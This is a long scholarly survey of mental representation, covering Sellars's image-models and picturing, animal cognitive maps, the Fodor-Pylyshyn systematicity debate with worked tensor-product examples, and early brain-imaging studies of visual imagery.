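Haag argues that they do. He agrees with McDowell that Sellars's image-models contain no claims, but rejects the description of experience as an amalgam, because imagination does more than order sensations. In Sellars's example of a pink ice cube, the sensation of pink is a state of a person, while the pink in the image-model belongs to an imagined cube, fills its volume and appears from a certain angle. Imagination therefore has to turn a state of the perceiver into a property of an object. Haag connects this with a phrase Sellars used elsewhere,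 "thinking in color about colored objects", though Sellars admitted that the sense in which this is thinking was very difficult to analyse.

Haag finds two sensory levels in Sellars. Sensations guide imagination from outside, and we never experience them as such. The resulting image-models are part of experience, and concepts have shaped them throughout. If Haag is right, Sellars can accept that concepts shape sensory consciousness and still deny that an image has the form of a judgement. This reading fits well with §24, where the perceiver both has a structured image and conceptualises it.

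Part of the defence appears to conflict with Sellars's argument. Haag writes that imagination already follows Kant's categories of quantity and quality when it constructs an image-model. The categories of relation and modality, which include substance, cause and actuality, enter only when the perceiver thinks of the object as existing independently and having causal powers. Image-models would then seem to have half of the categorial form that Sellars denied them.

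The bread recipe suggests a way to reconcile Haag's claim with step 4. For Kant, the categories of quantity and quality ensure that whatever we perceive has a measurable extent and that its sensory qualities have a degree. An imagination that follows them produces a model of a certain size with a colour of a certain strength. Neither feature is grammatical. A model can contain five apples without having any part that means "five". If Haag means that the imagination follows the categories in this way, his claim is compatible with step 4. But if he means that the model contains the categories, he has given up part of what he set out to defend.

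Haag also answers McDowell's objection that Sellars's intuitions contain too little. McDowell argued that a phrase like "this red pyramid" has only a fragment of the content of a judgement, whereas what we see is far richer. The phrase doesn't mention the exact shade of red or the slant of the sides. Haag replies that the phrase gets its content from the object that is present to the perceiver, with all the sensory detail of the image-model. This is convincing up to a point, since someone who looks at a paint sample and thinks "this shade" has a thought more specific than any colour word they know. But they can't reason about the shade while it remains an unnoticed detail of the model.

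### Concepts without propositions

Parra Jiménez reaches a similar position through a dispute among interpreters of Kant. Henry Allison and others held that the understanding combines sensory material into the representation of an object by making a judgement. Parra Jiménez replies that Kant distinguishes combining concepts from combining what the senses provide, and that only the first is judging. When Kant writes that the same function is at work in both, Parra Jiménez takes him to mean that they are analogous, not identical. Combining concepts can yield "This is a dog", while combining sensory material yields "this dog", which uses a concept but can't be true or false.

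Parra Jiménez uses this to criticise both sides of a debate between McDowell and Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus thought that concepts would interfere with perception and skilled action. Parra Jiménez argues that both men assumed that if perception is conceptual, it must have the structure of propositions. Without that assumption, concepts could be involved in how a perceiver picks out and handles things without any sentence-like thought about them. He acknowledges that McDowell's later view avoids the assumption.

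This is a good account of what Sellars calls intuitions, but it fits less well where Parra Jiménez extends it to images. He writes that, for both Sellars and McDowell, visual experience contains claims in the form of image-models. Sellars can't have meant that, because a claim must have the categorial form that §52 reserves for intuitions and be something a person could accept or reject. An image-model of a red pyramid is conceptual only in that concepts guided its construction, whereas "this red pyramid" is conceptual in the further sense that it has concepts as constituents.

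The two senses are easy to tell apart when something is missing. Suppose a pyramid has lost its tip and someone sees it as damaged. Their image-model may have a flat top, or imagination may fill in the tip from memory. Neither image-model has a part that means the tip is missing. To represent that, the perceiver needs a thought such as "this pyramid without a tip".

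## Since 1981: maps, animals and brains as cases of representation without logic

In his 1978 essay Sellars contrasted image-models, which have no grammar, with thoughts such as "this red pyramid", which do. Animals without language don't fit neatly into either category, because they find food and avoid predators as if they had information about particular things. In *Mental events*, Sellars (1981) argued that such animals can represent things without any logic.

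### Animals as map-makers

Sellars uses the term "representational system" for anything that represents objects as having certain features or relations. Languages, road maps and animals all qualify. Akagi (2009) explains in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* that a road map qualifies only because people can use it, whereas an animal makes and uses its own maps. Natural selection can produce such a system, as it did in bees, and Sellars thought that people are born with a primitive one too.

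One source of the idea was the psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied how rats learn mazes and proposed in the 1940s that they navigate by a "cognitive map" of where they are relative to their goal. Koons and Sachs point out that Sellars mentioned such maps in 1949, more than a decade before he wrote about picturing.

On this account, an inner state is about a particular object because of what it helps the animal do. *Wilfrid Sellarsʼ Theorie mentaler Repräsentation* (Brandhoff 2011) quotes Sellars as saying that a symbol represents an object by being "the focal point of a strategy for finding" it. When a dog returns to a buried bone, for example, one of its inner states guides it to the spot. Sellars explains characterising in a similar way. An animal represents an object as having a certain feature because it has a strategy for finding things with that feature.

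A thing can respond reliably to a feature of its surroundings without representing that feature. Iron rusts in water, but the rust doesn't represent the water as being any particular way. Sellars discusses a rat that has learned to leap at panels with triangles painted on them. According to Akagi, Sellars held that the rat represents a panel as triangular only if the state that makes it leap can also lead to other states, such as one that represents the panel as having three sides or pointed edges.

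### From smoke to fire

Sellars calls a system Humean if it moves from one representation to another without logical operators. The name refers to David Hume, who explained much of thinking by the association of ideas. An Aristotelian system can make the same moves, but it also has representations that contain "if", "not" or "all". Sellars's example is the step from smoke to fire:

| Humean system | Aristotelian system |
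| --- | --- |
| Smoke here. | If there is smoke anywhere, there is fire nearby. |
| Fire nearby. | Smoke here. |
| | Fire nearby. |

Suppose a deer smells smoke and comes to represent a fire nearby. It has no inner sentence with "if" in it, but its tendency to go from the first state to the second serves the same function. The deer has this tendency even in valleys it has never visited. The state "fire nearby" can lead to another, such as "river that way", and then to running. If smoke drifts over from a campsite every day and no fire follows, the tendency may weaken, so the deer can correct its inferences without representing them.

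The deer can also manage without "not" in many situations. If it knows two places to cross the river and finds the first one flooded, it can go to the second. A person might reason, "It's this one or that one, and it's not this one." The deer needs only two marked crossings on its inner map and a process that removes a mark when the water is too deep. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whom Koons and Sachs quote, similarly describes conditionals, negation and exclusion in animals as procedures the animals carry out, not parts of their images.

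But a missing mark is ambiguous, like a Jumblese name in ordinary type. The mark may be missing because there is no crossing or because the deer has never looked. The deer also can't use the rule in reverse. A person who accepts that smoke always means fire and learns there is no fire nearby can conclude that the grey cloud over the trees is not smoke.

People can also challenge one another's inferences. In an example from Koons and Sachs, someone infers a fire from a cloud, hears that the cloud is steam, and withdraws the conclusion. A bird usually has to eat a monarch butterfly to find out that it tastes foul, whereas a person can learn this from someone else and ask how they know.

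Sellars calls inferences uniformities in the occurrence of representational states, but Akagi argues that he did not mean just any uniformity. The deer's transition can count as an inference, unlike the succession of events in a thunderstorm, because evolution or the deer's own experience favoured it, so there is a way it ought to go. A stone cannot fall incorrectly, because nothing favoured its acceleration over any other.

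The robot Sellars described in 1960 does not fit well as either a Humean or an Aristotelian system. It prints a general line about thunder following lightning, which a Humean system could not do, and its wiring cancels the line after a counterexample. For Akagi, the point of representing a rule is to be able to examine it, but the robot cannot discuss whether its rule is a good one. So a system might have a symbol for "whenever" without being able to reason about its own reasoning, which suggests that moving from a Humean to an Aristotelian system takes at least two steps.

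### Propositional form without logical form

A Humean animal's representations have propositional form because they refer to things and characterise them, but they lack the "if", "not" and "all" of logical form. Sellars treats propositional form as more basic than logical form. An animal's representations can have propositional form alone, but a system that reasons with "not" must already be able to represent something as being a certain way.

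A representation can convey a lot without predicates. In an example from O'Shea, a writer of Jumblese needs only two letters to state that a red triangle is larger than a blue square, because one letter can combine several features, such as italics for red and a capital for triangular.

Logic would be harder in this notation. In English, we can deny that *a* is red by keeping the name and attaching "not" to "is red", and we can say that everything is red by keeping the predicate and replacing the name with "everything". But italics can't appear without a letter, so a Jumblese speaker has no separate sign for red to which "not" or "everything" could apply. This supports Sellars's view that separate subjects and predicates matter for negation and quantification, although simpler representations can do without them.

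If referring and characterising don't require separate symbols, an image-model might have propositional form after all. When a monkey sees a red fruit among leaves, the fruit-shaped region of its image-model could refer to the fruit, and the region's redness could characterise it, as a name and its bold type do in Jumblese. By the standard of *Mental Events*, whether they do so depends on how the monkey uses the model. Perhaps the monkey tracks the fruit while the branch sways, reaches for it because it is red, turns it round, finds the far side green and drops it. The monkey has then treated the fruit as one thing throughout, and redness as a feature the fruit turned out to have only in part.

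Sellars could answer that a second state, the monkey's counterpart of "this red fruit", has this function, and that the image-model only prompts that state. This is plausible for people, whose thoughts about an object can change while the view stays the same. It is less convincing for the monkey, because the second state would also have to represent the fruit without separate subjects and predicates, and it is not clear why the image-model could not be that state.

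So an image-model probably could have propositional form in a creature that used it in this way, but not merely by being an image of a fruit. This is compatible with Sellars's claim that image-models lack logical form, but fits less well with his claim that they lack categorial form, because one of the categories corresponds to "S is P" and the monkey has a rough equivalent. Sellars might reply that treating something as a thing with features does not amount to thinking of it *as* a thing with features.

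### What later philosophers kept of picturing

An animal's map has to picture the animal's surroundings, in Sellars's sense of a structural correspondence between natural objects, and guide its behaviour. Several philosophers later developed one or both of these ideas. *In Defense of Picturing* (Sachs 2018) compares three of these philosophers and adds Sachs's own account.

Paul Churchland moved furthest from language. In 1979 he argued that infants learn about the world rationally without sentences, and that the intellectual development of adults does not differ from theirs in kind. He soon found a possible mechanism in neural networks. If we treat the activation of each unit in a layer as a coordinate, every state of the layer is a point in a space. In a network that has learned to recognise colours, the point for red might be close to the point for orange and far from the point for green.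 The distances between the points would then match the similarities between the colours, even though the point for red is not itself red. Churchland called such a match between two sets of relations a second-order resemblance, and he held that the whole network of representations resembles the world, rather than each representation separately.

Churchland kept Sellars's structural correspondence and respect for science, but dropped the idea that thoughts are like inner sentences. This leaves a gap in his account, because an adult can think that nothing orange in the room is edible, and it is not obvious what in a space of points would stand for "nothing". If Sellars was right about the difference between Humean and Aristotelian systems, adults have gained an ability that infants lack, and Churchland's claim about adults is too strong.

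Ruth Millikan kept Sellars's idea that representations correspond to what they represent, but she explained differently why only some correspondences count as representation. She appealed to history, where Sellars had appealed to the habits of speakers or the wiring of the robot. A bee's dance represents food in a certain direction because earlier dances that corresponded to the location of food in the same way led bees to it, which helped this kind of dance survive. There are therefore standards in nature that require neither a community nor reasoning. Millikan also dropped Sellars's view that inferences determine content, a departure she herself called heretical.

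Millikan also held that the simplest representations describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. She named them "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Koons and Sachs use the example of a prairie dog's alarm call, which is caused by a predator and makes other prairie dogs take cover. Millikan thinks that storing a fact with no immediate use is a more advanced ability, and more recently she has suggested that only humans have it. Sachs notes that Carruthers, by contrast, thinks honeybees have purely descriptive representations.

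Huw Price is less interested in how brains work. He distinguishes e-representations, states that vary systematically with something in the environment, from i-representations, which have content because of their role in inference. A fuel gauge's reading is an e-representation. "Cruelty is wrong" is an i-representation, because people can give reasons for it and draw conclusions from it whether or not it tracks anything. Price concludes that philosophers need not look for a special object for each kind of statement. He acknowledges that his distinction is close to Sellars's distinction between picturing and signifying. But he drops most of Sellars's interest in mechanisms, and Sachs complains that he hardly engages with the sciences that could explain how e-representations work.

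Sachs reads picturing as a theory of how brains represent without language, by mapping the surroundings in which an animal moves. He uses this reading against the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that minds without language have no representational content. He thinks they assume that all content is like the content of sentences. An infant might instead map other people's behaviour before it can talk, which would help to explain how it learns a language.

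Sachs describes the mechanism using predictive processing, a theory on which the brain continually predicts what the senses will register and uses the errors to adjust its predictions. He draws in particular on the philosopher Andy Clark, whose version emphasises predictions that help an animal act. The theory adds to picturing a way for a map to improve while the animal is using it, which Sellars's examples mostly lacked.

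As Sachs admits, this account separates picturing from signifying more than Sellars intended. For Sellars, the same sentence could do both. A prediction about what the eyes will register next is not a sentence, so we still need an explanation of how such predictions connect with what people say. These predictions are in some ways closer to Sellars's image-models, which also have a point of view and prepare the perceiver for what comes next.

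### Whether picturing revives the Given

The Given would be something a mind receives without using concepts and that still justifies its beliefs. Sellars called it a myth because only something with conceptual content can be a reason for a belief. Richard Rorty, Brandom and McDowell admired this argument and suspected that inner representations without concepts would bring the myth back.

James O'Shea's chapter in *Self, Language, and World* (O'Shea and Rubenstein 2010) explains Rorty's and McDowell's reasoning. Rorty thought that we can test whether a belief represents the world accurately only by asking whether it is justified, so we should "skip the representing and just stick to the justifying." McDowell could not see how content without concepts could be anybody's reason for believing something.

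O'Shea answers with an example from Jay Rosenberg, a student of Sellars, in which a man named Bruno mistakes a bush for a bear. The concept *bear* shapes what Bruno sees, but the bush must also affect his inner state. Rosenberg asks us to imagine a boulder, a sapling or a raccoon in place of the bush while everything else stays the same. Some aspects of Bruno's inner state would change with the object, whatever he had learned. Rosenberg calls these aspects the bush's "internal counterpart". They represent the bush without concepts and help to explain why Bruno has the experience he does.

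The counterpart is not a reason for Bruno to believe anything, and he may not know he has it, so it isn't Given in Sellars's sense. This seems a good reply as long as nobody uses the counterpart as evidence. A scientist who did would be relying on a theory about Bruno, which has conceptual content.

*Mental Events* is open to a more specific version of the objection, because Sellars was willing to classify a state of the trained rat with our sentence "This is triangular", which could seem to turn a mere cause into a reason. Akagi replies that Sellars had long distinguished rules for those who can understand them, such as "If you have made a promise, keep it", from rules for things that can't understand anything, such as "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour". The rat's states are subject only to the second kind. Comparing one of them with our sentence draws an analogy between their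 roles, and the rat still cannot justify anything.

### Whether it adds anything to inferential role

Sellars held that a word gets its meaning from its role in perception, inference and action, and critics have asked why he also needed picturing. The problem is worse because nobody can compare a picture with the world without using language. Rosenberg accepted this, and wrote that to find out whether "*a* is red" is a correct picture, we only have to find out whether *a* is red.

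Koons and Sachs answer with the example of Isabella, a traveller who believes that Chicago is south of Urbana, when it is to the north-east. She sets off south from Urbana and does not reach Chicago. She also believes that dipping a match in water will light it, and the match does not light. Her beliefs may be consistent with each other, but her map does not match the world. This mismatch explains why her plans fail and why she has reason to revise her map. She does not need to inspect the mismatch for it to have these effects.

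A critic could point out that if Isabella's use of "Chicago" partly consists of what she says when she arrives there, the word's role already connects it with the city. This seems right about meaning, to which picturing adds little. But the role covers only what people are disposed to say and do, and does not explain why some ways of speaking and acting succeed. To explain that, we have to describe how the arrangement of Isabella's representations matches or fails to match the arrangement of the cities.

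The concept of picturing also helps account for how animals represent the world. Brandom explains content in terms of commitments and entitlements, which people have because they hold one another to what they say. A rabbit has no commitments or entitlements, but it seems to know the way to its burrow.

### Whether a descriptive map can guide action

In *Naturalism and Ontology* (1979), Sellars observed that maps have no logical connectives and no words for actions. A map may show that Chicago is north-east of Urbana, but it contains no instruction to go there. Koons and Sachs ask how something purely descriptive could guide an animal, which has no language for working out what to do.

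According to Brandhoff, Sellars's own answer was to divide the system into a map and a second part that combines information from the map with the system's goals to produce behaviour. Sellars illustrated this with a guided missile that adjusts its course using an inner map. On this view, the map doesn't need words for actions because the second part supplies the goal.

Koons and Sachs think the connection between representation and action is closer. They argue that an animal can go directly from representing a predator to fleeing, without a premise such as "If there is a predator, flee." The argument relies on a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If every inference needed an extra premise to license its conclusion, adding that premise would produce a new inference that needed another, and so on without end. Some steps must therefore be acceptable without an extra premise, and there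 is no reason a step from a representation to an action could not be one of them.

They conclude that a map looks purely descriptive only when we consider it apart from its use. Likewise, an animal's inner state represents a brown lion crouching in tall grass when considered in isolation, but a dangerous lion when considered as part of a system that makes the animal run.

The regress argument shows that an animal can act on a map without a rule written on it, but not that the map has to represent danger. In another of their examples, a rabbit arrives at a landmark and updates its position on its inner map. If it is frightened, it goes one way to shelter, and if it is hungry, it goes another way to berries. The same map serves both purposes, which is easier to explain if the map describes where things are and the rabbit's current need determines how it uses that information. The prairie dog's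 alarm call, which has only one use, fits Millikan's account better. Animals may well have both kinds of representation.

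## 1988–1991: whether neural networks can have sentence-like structure

In 1975 Fodor could say that nobody had a remotely plausible alternative to an inner language. By the mid-1980s researchers called connectionists had one, and were modelling perception, memory and language with neural networks, which need not store any sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that such networks either cannot explain the systematicity of thought or explain it only by containing inner sentences.

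### Two machines that infer A from "A and B"

Connectionists and their critics agreed that minds contain representations. They disagreed about whether a representation can have other representations as parts, or constituents, the way a sentence has words.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines. One has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A", so the machine only has to copy part of what is already there. The other machine is a network with one unit labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A". When the first becomes active, it activates the second. The first unit has no parts corresponding to the parts of its label, and the network would run exactly as before if someone relabelled the units "rain" and "umbrella".

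Many networks spread each representation over a large number of units. The representation then has physical parts, but those parts may not have the right kind of meaning. Even if one unit in the pattern for *cup* stands for having a handle, that unit is more like a clause in a definition of "cup" than like the word "Mary" in "John loves Mary".

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system classical if it meets two conditions. First, its complex representations have constituents, and the meanings and arrangement of those constituents determine the meaning of the whole. Second, its processes are sensitive to that structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat these conditions as the requirements for a language of thought.

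A classical system represents "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" by arranging the same constituents differently, which explains why people who can think one can also think the other. A network with a separate unit for each thought might have either unit without the other, so nothing connects the two abilities.

*Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one. A network would implement a language of thought the way a computer's circuits implement a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to the idea that the brain is a network in this sense, but they thought the psychology would then be about the sentences of the language of thought.

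### What an architecture guarantees

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a systematic network. A designer could add a unit for *bRa* to every network with a unit for *aRb*. But they argued that connectionist principles equally permit a network with only one of these units, and so don't explain why human minds have no such gaps.

The claim is about architecture, meaning the basic kinds of representation and operation a system has. An architecture explains systematicity only if it, or some further mechanism the theory specifies, guarantees that a mind that can represent *aRb* can also represent *bRa*. Training one network until it handles both is not enough. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that a single network with compositional abilities would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such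 abilities would.

It is less clear that classical architecture meets this standard. Fodor and Pylyshyn assume a grammar in which "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and any noun phrase can stand on either side of "loves". But a classical system could have one class of names for subjects and another for objects, with "John" only in the first. Such a system would have constituents and rules that respond to them, but could not represent that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never divide noun phrases in this way, but having constituents does not by itself rule out such a division. The classical explanation therefore also needs an extra assumption, though a much smaller one than a separate stipulation for each pair of thoughts.

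### What the argument implies about images

The argument targets representations without constituents, whereas pictures usually have parts that depict parts of a thing. In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn note that Hume thought of mental representations as rather like pictures. His theory of association lacked an operation that could use their structure. An associationist with structured representations is, they write, "in the position of having the can but not the opener." They add that Hume helped himself to such an operation by allowing imagination to take ideas apart and recombine them, so that a horse and a horn make a unicorn.

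Maps are systematic too. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that a map with Boston north of New York could be rearranged to put New York north of Boston. As with the drawing of the cup and the book, this systematicity is evidence that the representation has reusable parts, but not that it is made of sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from inference. Anyone who can infer "John went to the store" from a statement about John and Mary, and from one about John, Mary, Susan and Sally, can also infer it from one about John, Mary and Susan. A classical system handles all three inferences with one rule that detaches part of a conjunction, while a network could have the connections for two of them and lack the third. Cropping a picture is a little like applying this rule, but pictures have no similar operation for "or" or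 "not". The argument from inference therefore gives more support to logical form than the example of John and the girl does.

This difference affects what each side can say about animals. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that any animal that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. If they were right, animals have structured representations. Sellars could accept that conclusion, since representing one thing as larger than another requires no "if" or "all".

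### Why labels for roles are not enough

To distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", a network has to mark who occupies which role, a problem called role-filler binding. Some connectionists suggested a separate unit for each combination, such as *John-agent* for John as the one who loves and *Mary-patient* for Mary as the one who is loved.

Fodor and Pylyshyn show that this suggestion fails for sentences with two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activate the same units: *John-agent*, *loves*, *Mary-patient*, *Bill-agent*, *hates* and *Sally-patient*. More specific units, such as one for the agent who loves Mary, would distinguish the two sentences, but the network would then need about as many units as there are sentences. The suggestion doesn't explain systematicity either. If *John-agent* and *John-patient* are simple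 units, they have no more in common than *John-agent* and *has-a-handle*.

The connectionist Paul Smolensky had suggested another kind of constituent. The pattern for a cup with coffee includes features such as hot liquid and a burnt odour, which the pattern for an empty cup lacks, so these features could represent coffee. He accepted that the pattern for coffee would be somewhat different in a can or on a tree, and that these patterns would share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that inference needs more than resemblance. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

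### Tensor products

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) gave a more exact answer, which he says began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He represents each filler and each role by its own vector and combines the vectors by multiplication.

Suppose that a network uses these vectors, and let us leave out the verb to keep the example small:

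- cat = (1, 2)
- dog = (3, 1)
- agent = (1, 0)
- patient = (0, 1)

The simplest way to represent a cat chasing a dog would be to add the two animals' vectors, but the sum is (4, 3) whichever animal does the chasing, because the order of addition makes no difference.

Smolensky's method first binds each animal to its role. To bind the cat to the agent role, we multiply each number in the cat vector by each number in the agent vector and arrange the four products in a grid, or matrix. This is the tensor product of the two vectors. We do the same for the dog and the patient role, and then add the matrices position by position:

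```
cat as agent     dog as patient     cat chases dog
   1  0              0  3                1  3
   2  0       +      0  1        =       2  1
```

If the dog chases the cat, the result is different:

```
dog as agent     cat as patient     dog chases cat
   3  0              0  1                3  1
   1  0       +      0  2        =       1  2
```

In general, if the fillers are *f₁*, *f₂* and so on, and their roles are *r₁*, *r₂* and so on, the whole structure is

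*f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …*

where ⊗ stands for the tensor product.

To find out who is chasing, we multiply the matrix by the agent vector (1, 0). For each row, we multiply the first number by 1 and the second by 0, and add the results. For "cat chases dog", the row (1, 3) gives 1 and the row (2, 1) gives 2, which makes (1, 2), the vector for the cat. Multiplying by the patient vector (0, 1) gives (3, 1), the vector for the dog. For "dog chases cat", multiplying by the agent vector gives (3, 1). The cat has the same vector whether it chases or is chased, so the method avoids the problem in the coffee example.

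With these role vectors, the method is hardly new, because the left column of the matrix represents the agent and the right column represents the patient. Many earlier networks kept a separate block of units for each position. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven blocks of input units, one for each of seven neighbouring letters. Smolensky wanted to allow networks in which every unit helps to represent every constituent.

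We can get such a network by changing the role vectors to agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1):

```
cat as agent     dog as patient     cat chases dog
   1  1              3  -3               4  -2
   2  2       +      1  -1       =       3   1
```

Neither column of this matrix is now an animal's vector, and each row mixes numbers from both animals. (The second row matches the dog's vector only by coincidence.) But multiplying the matrix by the new agent vector gives (2, 4), twice the cat vector, and multiplying it by the new patient vector gives (6, 2), twice the dog vector. The factor of two appears because (1, 1) and (1, −1) each give 2 when multiplied by themselves. Exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, which for two roles means that neither is a multiple of the other. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure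 of Artificial Neural Networks* that recovery can still be highly accurate when this condition fails.

Two clauses again cause difficulty. If we add the matrix for "cat chases dog" to the one for "bird chases fish", we get the same total as for "cat chases fish" and "bird chases dog", since both pairs contain the same four bindings. Smolensky's solution is to apply the method again, binding the matrix for one clause to a vector for "first clause" and the other matrix to a vector for "second clause", and then adding the results. This keeps the clauses apart, but the example now takes eight numbers instead of four, and every further level of structure multiplies the total again. If a network has too few units for a structure, the representation gradually loses accuracy rather than failing all at once.

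### Whether the constituents are really there

Fodor and McLaughlin answered Smolensky in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if the first is present whenever the second is. By this definition, "the cat" is present whenever someone writes "The cat chases the dog", but a network can be in the state with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1) without also being in the state given by the vector for the cat.

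Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, separates two complaints in their paper. The first is that Smolensky confuses having structure with representing it. The phrase "the first word of *Hamlet*" refers to a word without containing it, and a tensor product might similarly encode a sentence's structure without having that structure. The more serious complaint is that if the cat's vector is not in the network, it cannot cause anything, so no process can be sensitive to it. Tensor products would then meet at most the first condition for a classical system, not the second.

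The example suggests that the causal complaint is wrong. Take the matrix for "cat chases dog" with the mixed role vectors, and reverse the signs in its right-hand column:

```
cat chases dog     dog chases cat
   4  -2              4   2
   3   1              3  -1
```

The result is exactly what we get by binding the dog to (1, 1) and the cat to (1, −1). The same change of sign swaps agent and patient for any two fillers, including ones the network has never combined. It is a general operation on structure, and a network could carry it out with fixed connections, without ever producing the vector for the cat or the dog.

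The process here is structure-sensitive because its result depends in a regular way on which filler has which role. Fodor and McLaughlin could object that the causes are the activities of the four units, not the constituents, but a word on a tape also has its effects through the physical properties of its marks.

Chalmers (1990), in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, gave experimental evidence of the same kind, using a network design by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack. A Pollack network learns to reproduce several vectors after passing them through a layer with far fewer units. The pattern in that layer is then a compressed code for the whole group, which the network can use as part of a larger structure. Chalmers encoded active and passive sentences in this way, then trained a second network to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive counterpart without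 first unpacking the words. The second network also succeeded with sentences outside its training set. This shows that a network can learn to use structure that is only implicit in a vector, at least for a small collection of very similar sentences.

### Two kinds of compositionality

The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed in 1990 that the two sides had different kinds of compositionality in mind. In *concatenative* compositionality, a complex representation physically contains its constituents, as a line of print contains words. *Functional* compositionality requires only general and reliable processes that build the complex representation from its constituents and recover the constituents from it. Tensor products with mixed role vectors have functional compositionality without the concatenative kind.

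Van Gelder thought that a language of thought had to be concatenative. In a passage Aydede quotes, he describes the classical and connectionist approaches as "two very different ways of implementing compositional structure." On this view connectionists could escape the dilemma, because their networks could have constituents without inner sentences.

Aydede disagrees. He points out that logicians can write the same logic in many notations. A notation for "and" has to give each pair of sentences its own conjunction and let us recover the pair from it, but it doesn't have to place the two sentences next to each other. Aydede concludes that if networks like Smolensky's can meet both of the conditions from 1988, they have a language of thought, and one of an interestingly new kind.

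Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper supports both readings. Its two official conditions don't mention concatenation, but when they describe the machine with the tape, they say that the expression for "A and B" literally contains the one for "A". To that extent, the dispute is about what to call a language of thought. Functional compositionality seems the more useful idea for understanding how a mind or network works, because it concerns what the system can do with its states. Under this idea, we also can't rule out constituents merely because we see no separate pieces in an activation vector.

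Smolensky's own reason for rejecting the label "implementation" had more to do with processing. He thought a network that merely implemented a symbolic program would be as brittle as the program, even if it ran faster and tolerated damage better. He wanted networks to process tensor products by satisfying many weak constraints at once, so that symbolic rules would describe the results only approximately. Evidence could settle this disagreement. A system implements the rules if they predict everything it does, including its mistakes, but not if their predictions fail in ways that the vectors explain.

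### Where the exchange stood

Neither side persuaded the other. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the proposed counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. It then gives another argument for the same conclusion and scores the debate "LOT 3, Visitors 1" in favor of a language of thought. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the new models met the challenge. In *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)* (1997), Fodor still rejected Smolensky's solution. By then Smolensky held that his vectors encode classical tree structures, and that these trees explain compositionality without being causes. Fodor thought this sounded like "the offer of a free lunch".

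The tensor product refutes the claim that a network must either lack constituents or lay them out like words on a tape. It is harder to say whether it meets the demand for a guarantee. If a system has vectors for the cat, the dog and both roles, can bind any filler to any role, and can represent the cat chasing the dog, then it can also represent the dog chasing the cat. This is as good a guarantee as a classical grammar provides. But Smolensky specified the binding operation himself, and connectionism as such doesn't require a network to have it. A connectionist explanation of human systematicity would also have to show why learning or evolution produces networks that bind in this way. Researchers could later look for such bindings in networks that nobody had designed to have them.

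Finding recoverable constituents in a representation would not settle whether it is built like a sentence or like a picture. Smolensky says that his analysis applies equally well to images and speech. In one of his examples, the roles are moments in time and the fillers are amounts of energy in a sound, which gives a kind of graph. We could also use the squares of a three-by-three grid as roles, bind the cup to the left-hand square of the middle row and the book to the right-hand square, and add the results. The resulting vector would have recoverable constituents, and it would be systematic, since we could swap the cup and the book. But we would still have no way to represent that the cup is not on the left. We could add a vector for "not" and bind it to its own role, but it would mean "not" only if the rest of the system used it to draw the right inferences.

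## Since 1993: what brain recordings, brain damage and people without imagery have shown

Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone could not reveal the format of mental images, but he allowed that physiological data might. By the early 1990s, psychologists could collect such data by scanning people's brains while they imagined things.

### Location and format

If a scan shows activity in visual parts of the brain when someone imagines a cup beside a book, we learn where some of the imagining happens. But a visual area could in principle work with descriptions. Pylyshyn makes a similar point about computers, which can store a photo in a JPEG file without laying out the data in the shape of the photo.

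To learn about format, researchers have to find out how brain activity changes when the imagined content changes. If imagining the cup further to the right always shifts activity to a corresponding place in some brain area, then position in that area carries information about position in the imagined scene. The format is iconic only if other parts of the brain also use position in this way, because an experimenter may find information in the activity that the brain doesn't use.

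### Imagined letters in early visual cortex

Area 17, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in view. The back of the area responds to the centre of gaze, and parts further forward respond to points further from the centre.

In *Visual Mental Imagery Activates Topographically Organized Visual Cortex*, Kosslyn, Alpert and colleagues (1993) used positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow, to test whether imagery uses this map. Sixteen people with their eyes closed heard the names of letters and answered questions such as whether the capital has only straight lines. They imagined the letters as small as possible in one block of trials and as large as possible in another. Imagining small letters produced more blood flow about 88 millimetres behind a landmark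 near the middle of the brain, and imagining large letters produced more about 69 millimetres behind it. Seeing small patterns also produces activity farther back than seeing large ones.

The main analysis left out three people whose response times suggested they had not followed the instructions about size. With all 16 included, the pattern was the same but weaker. The researchers also warned that the activity might have been in another mapped area close to area 17.

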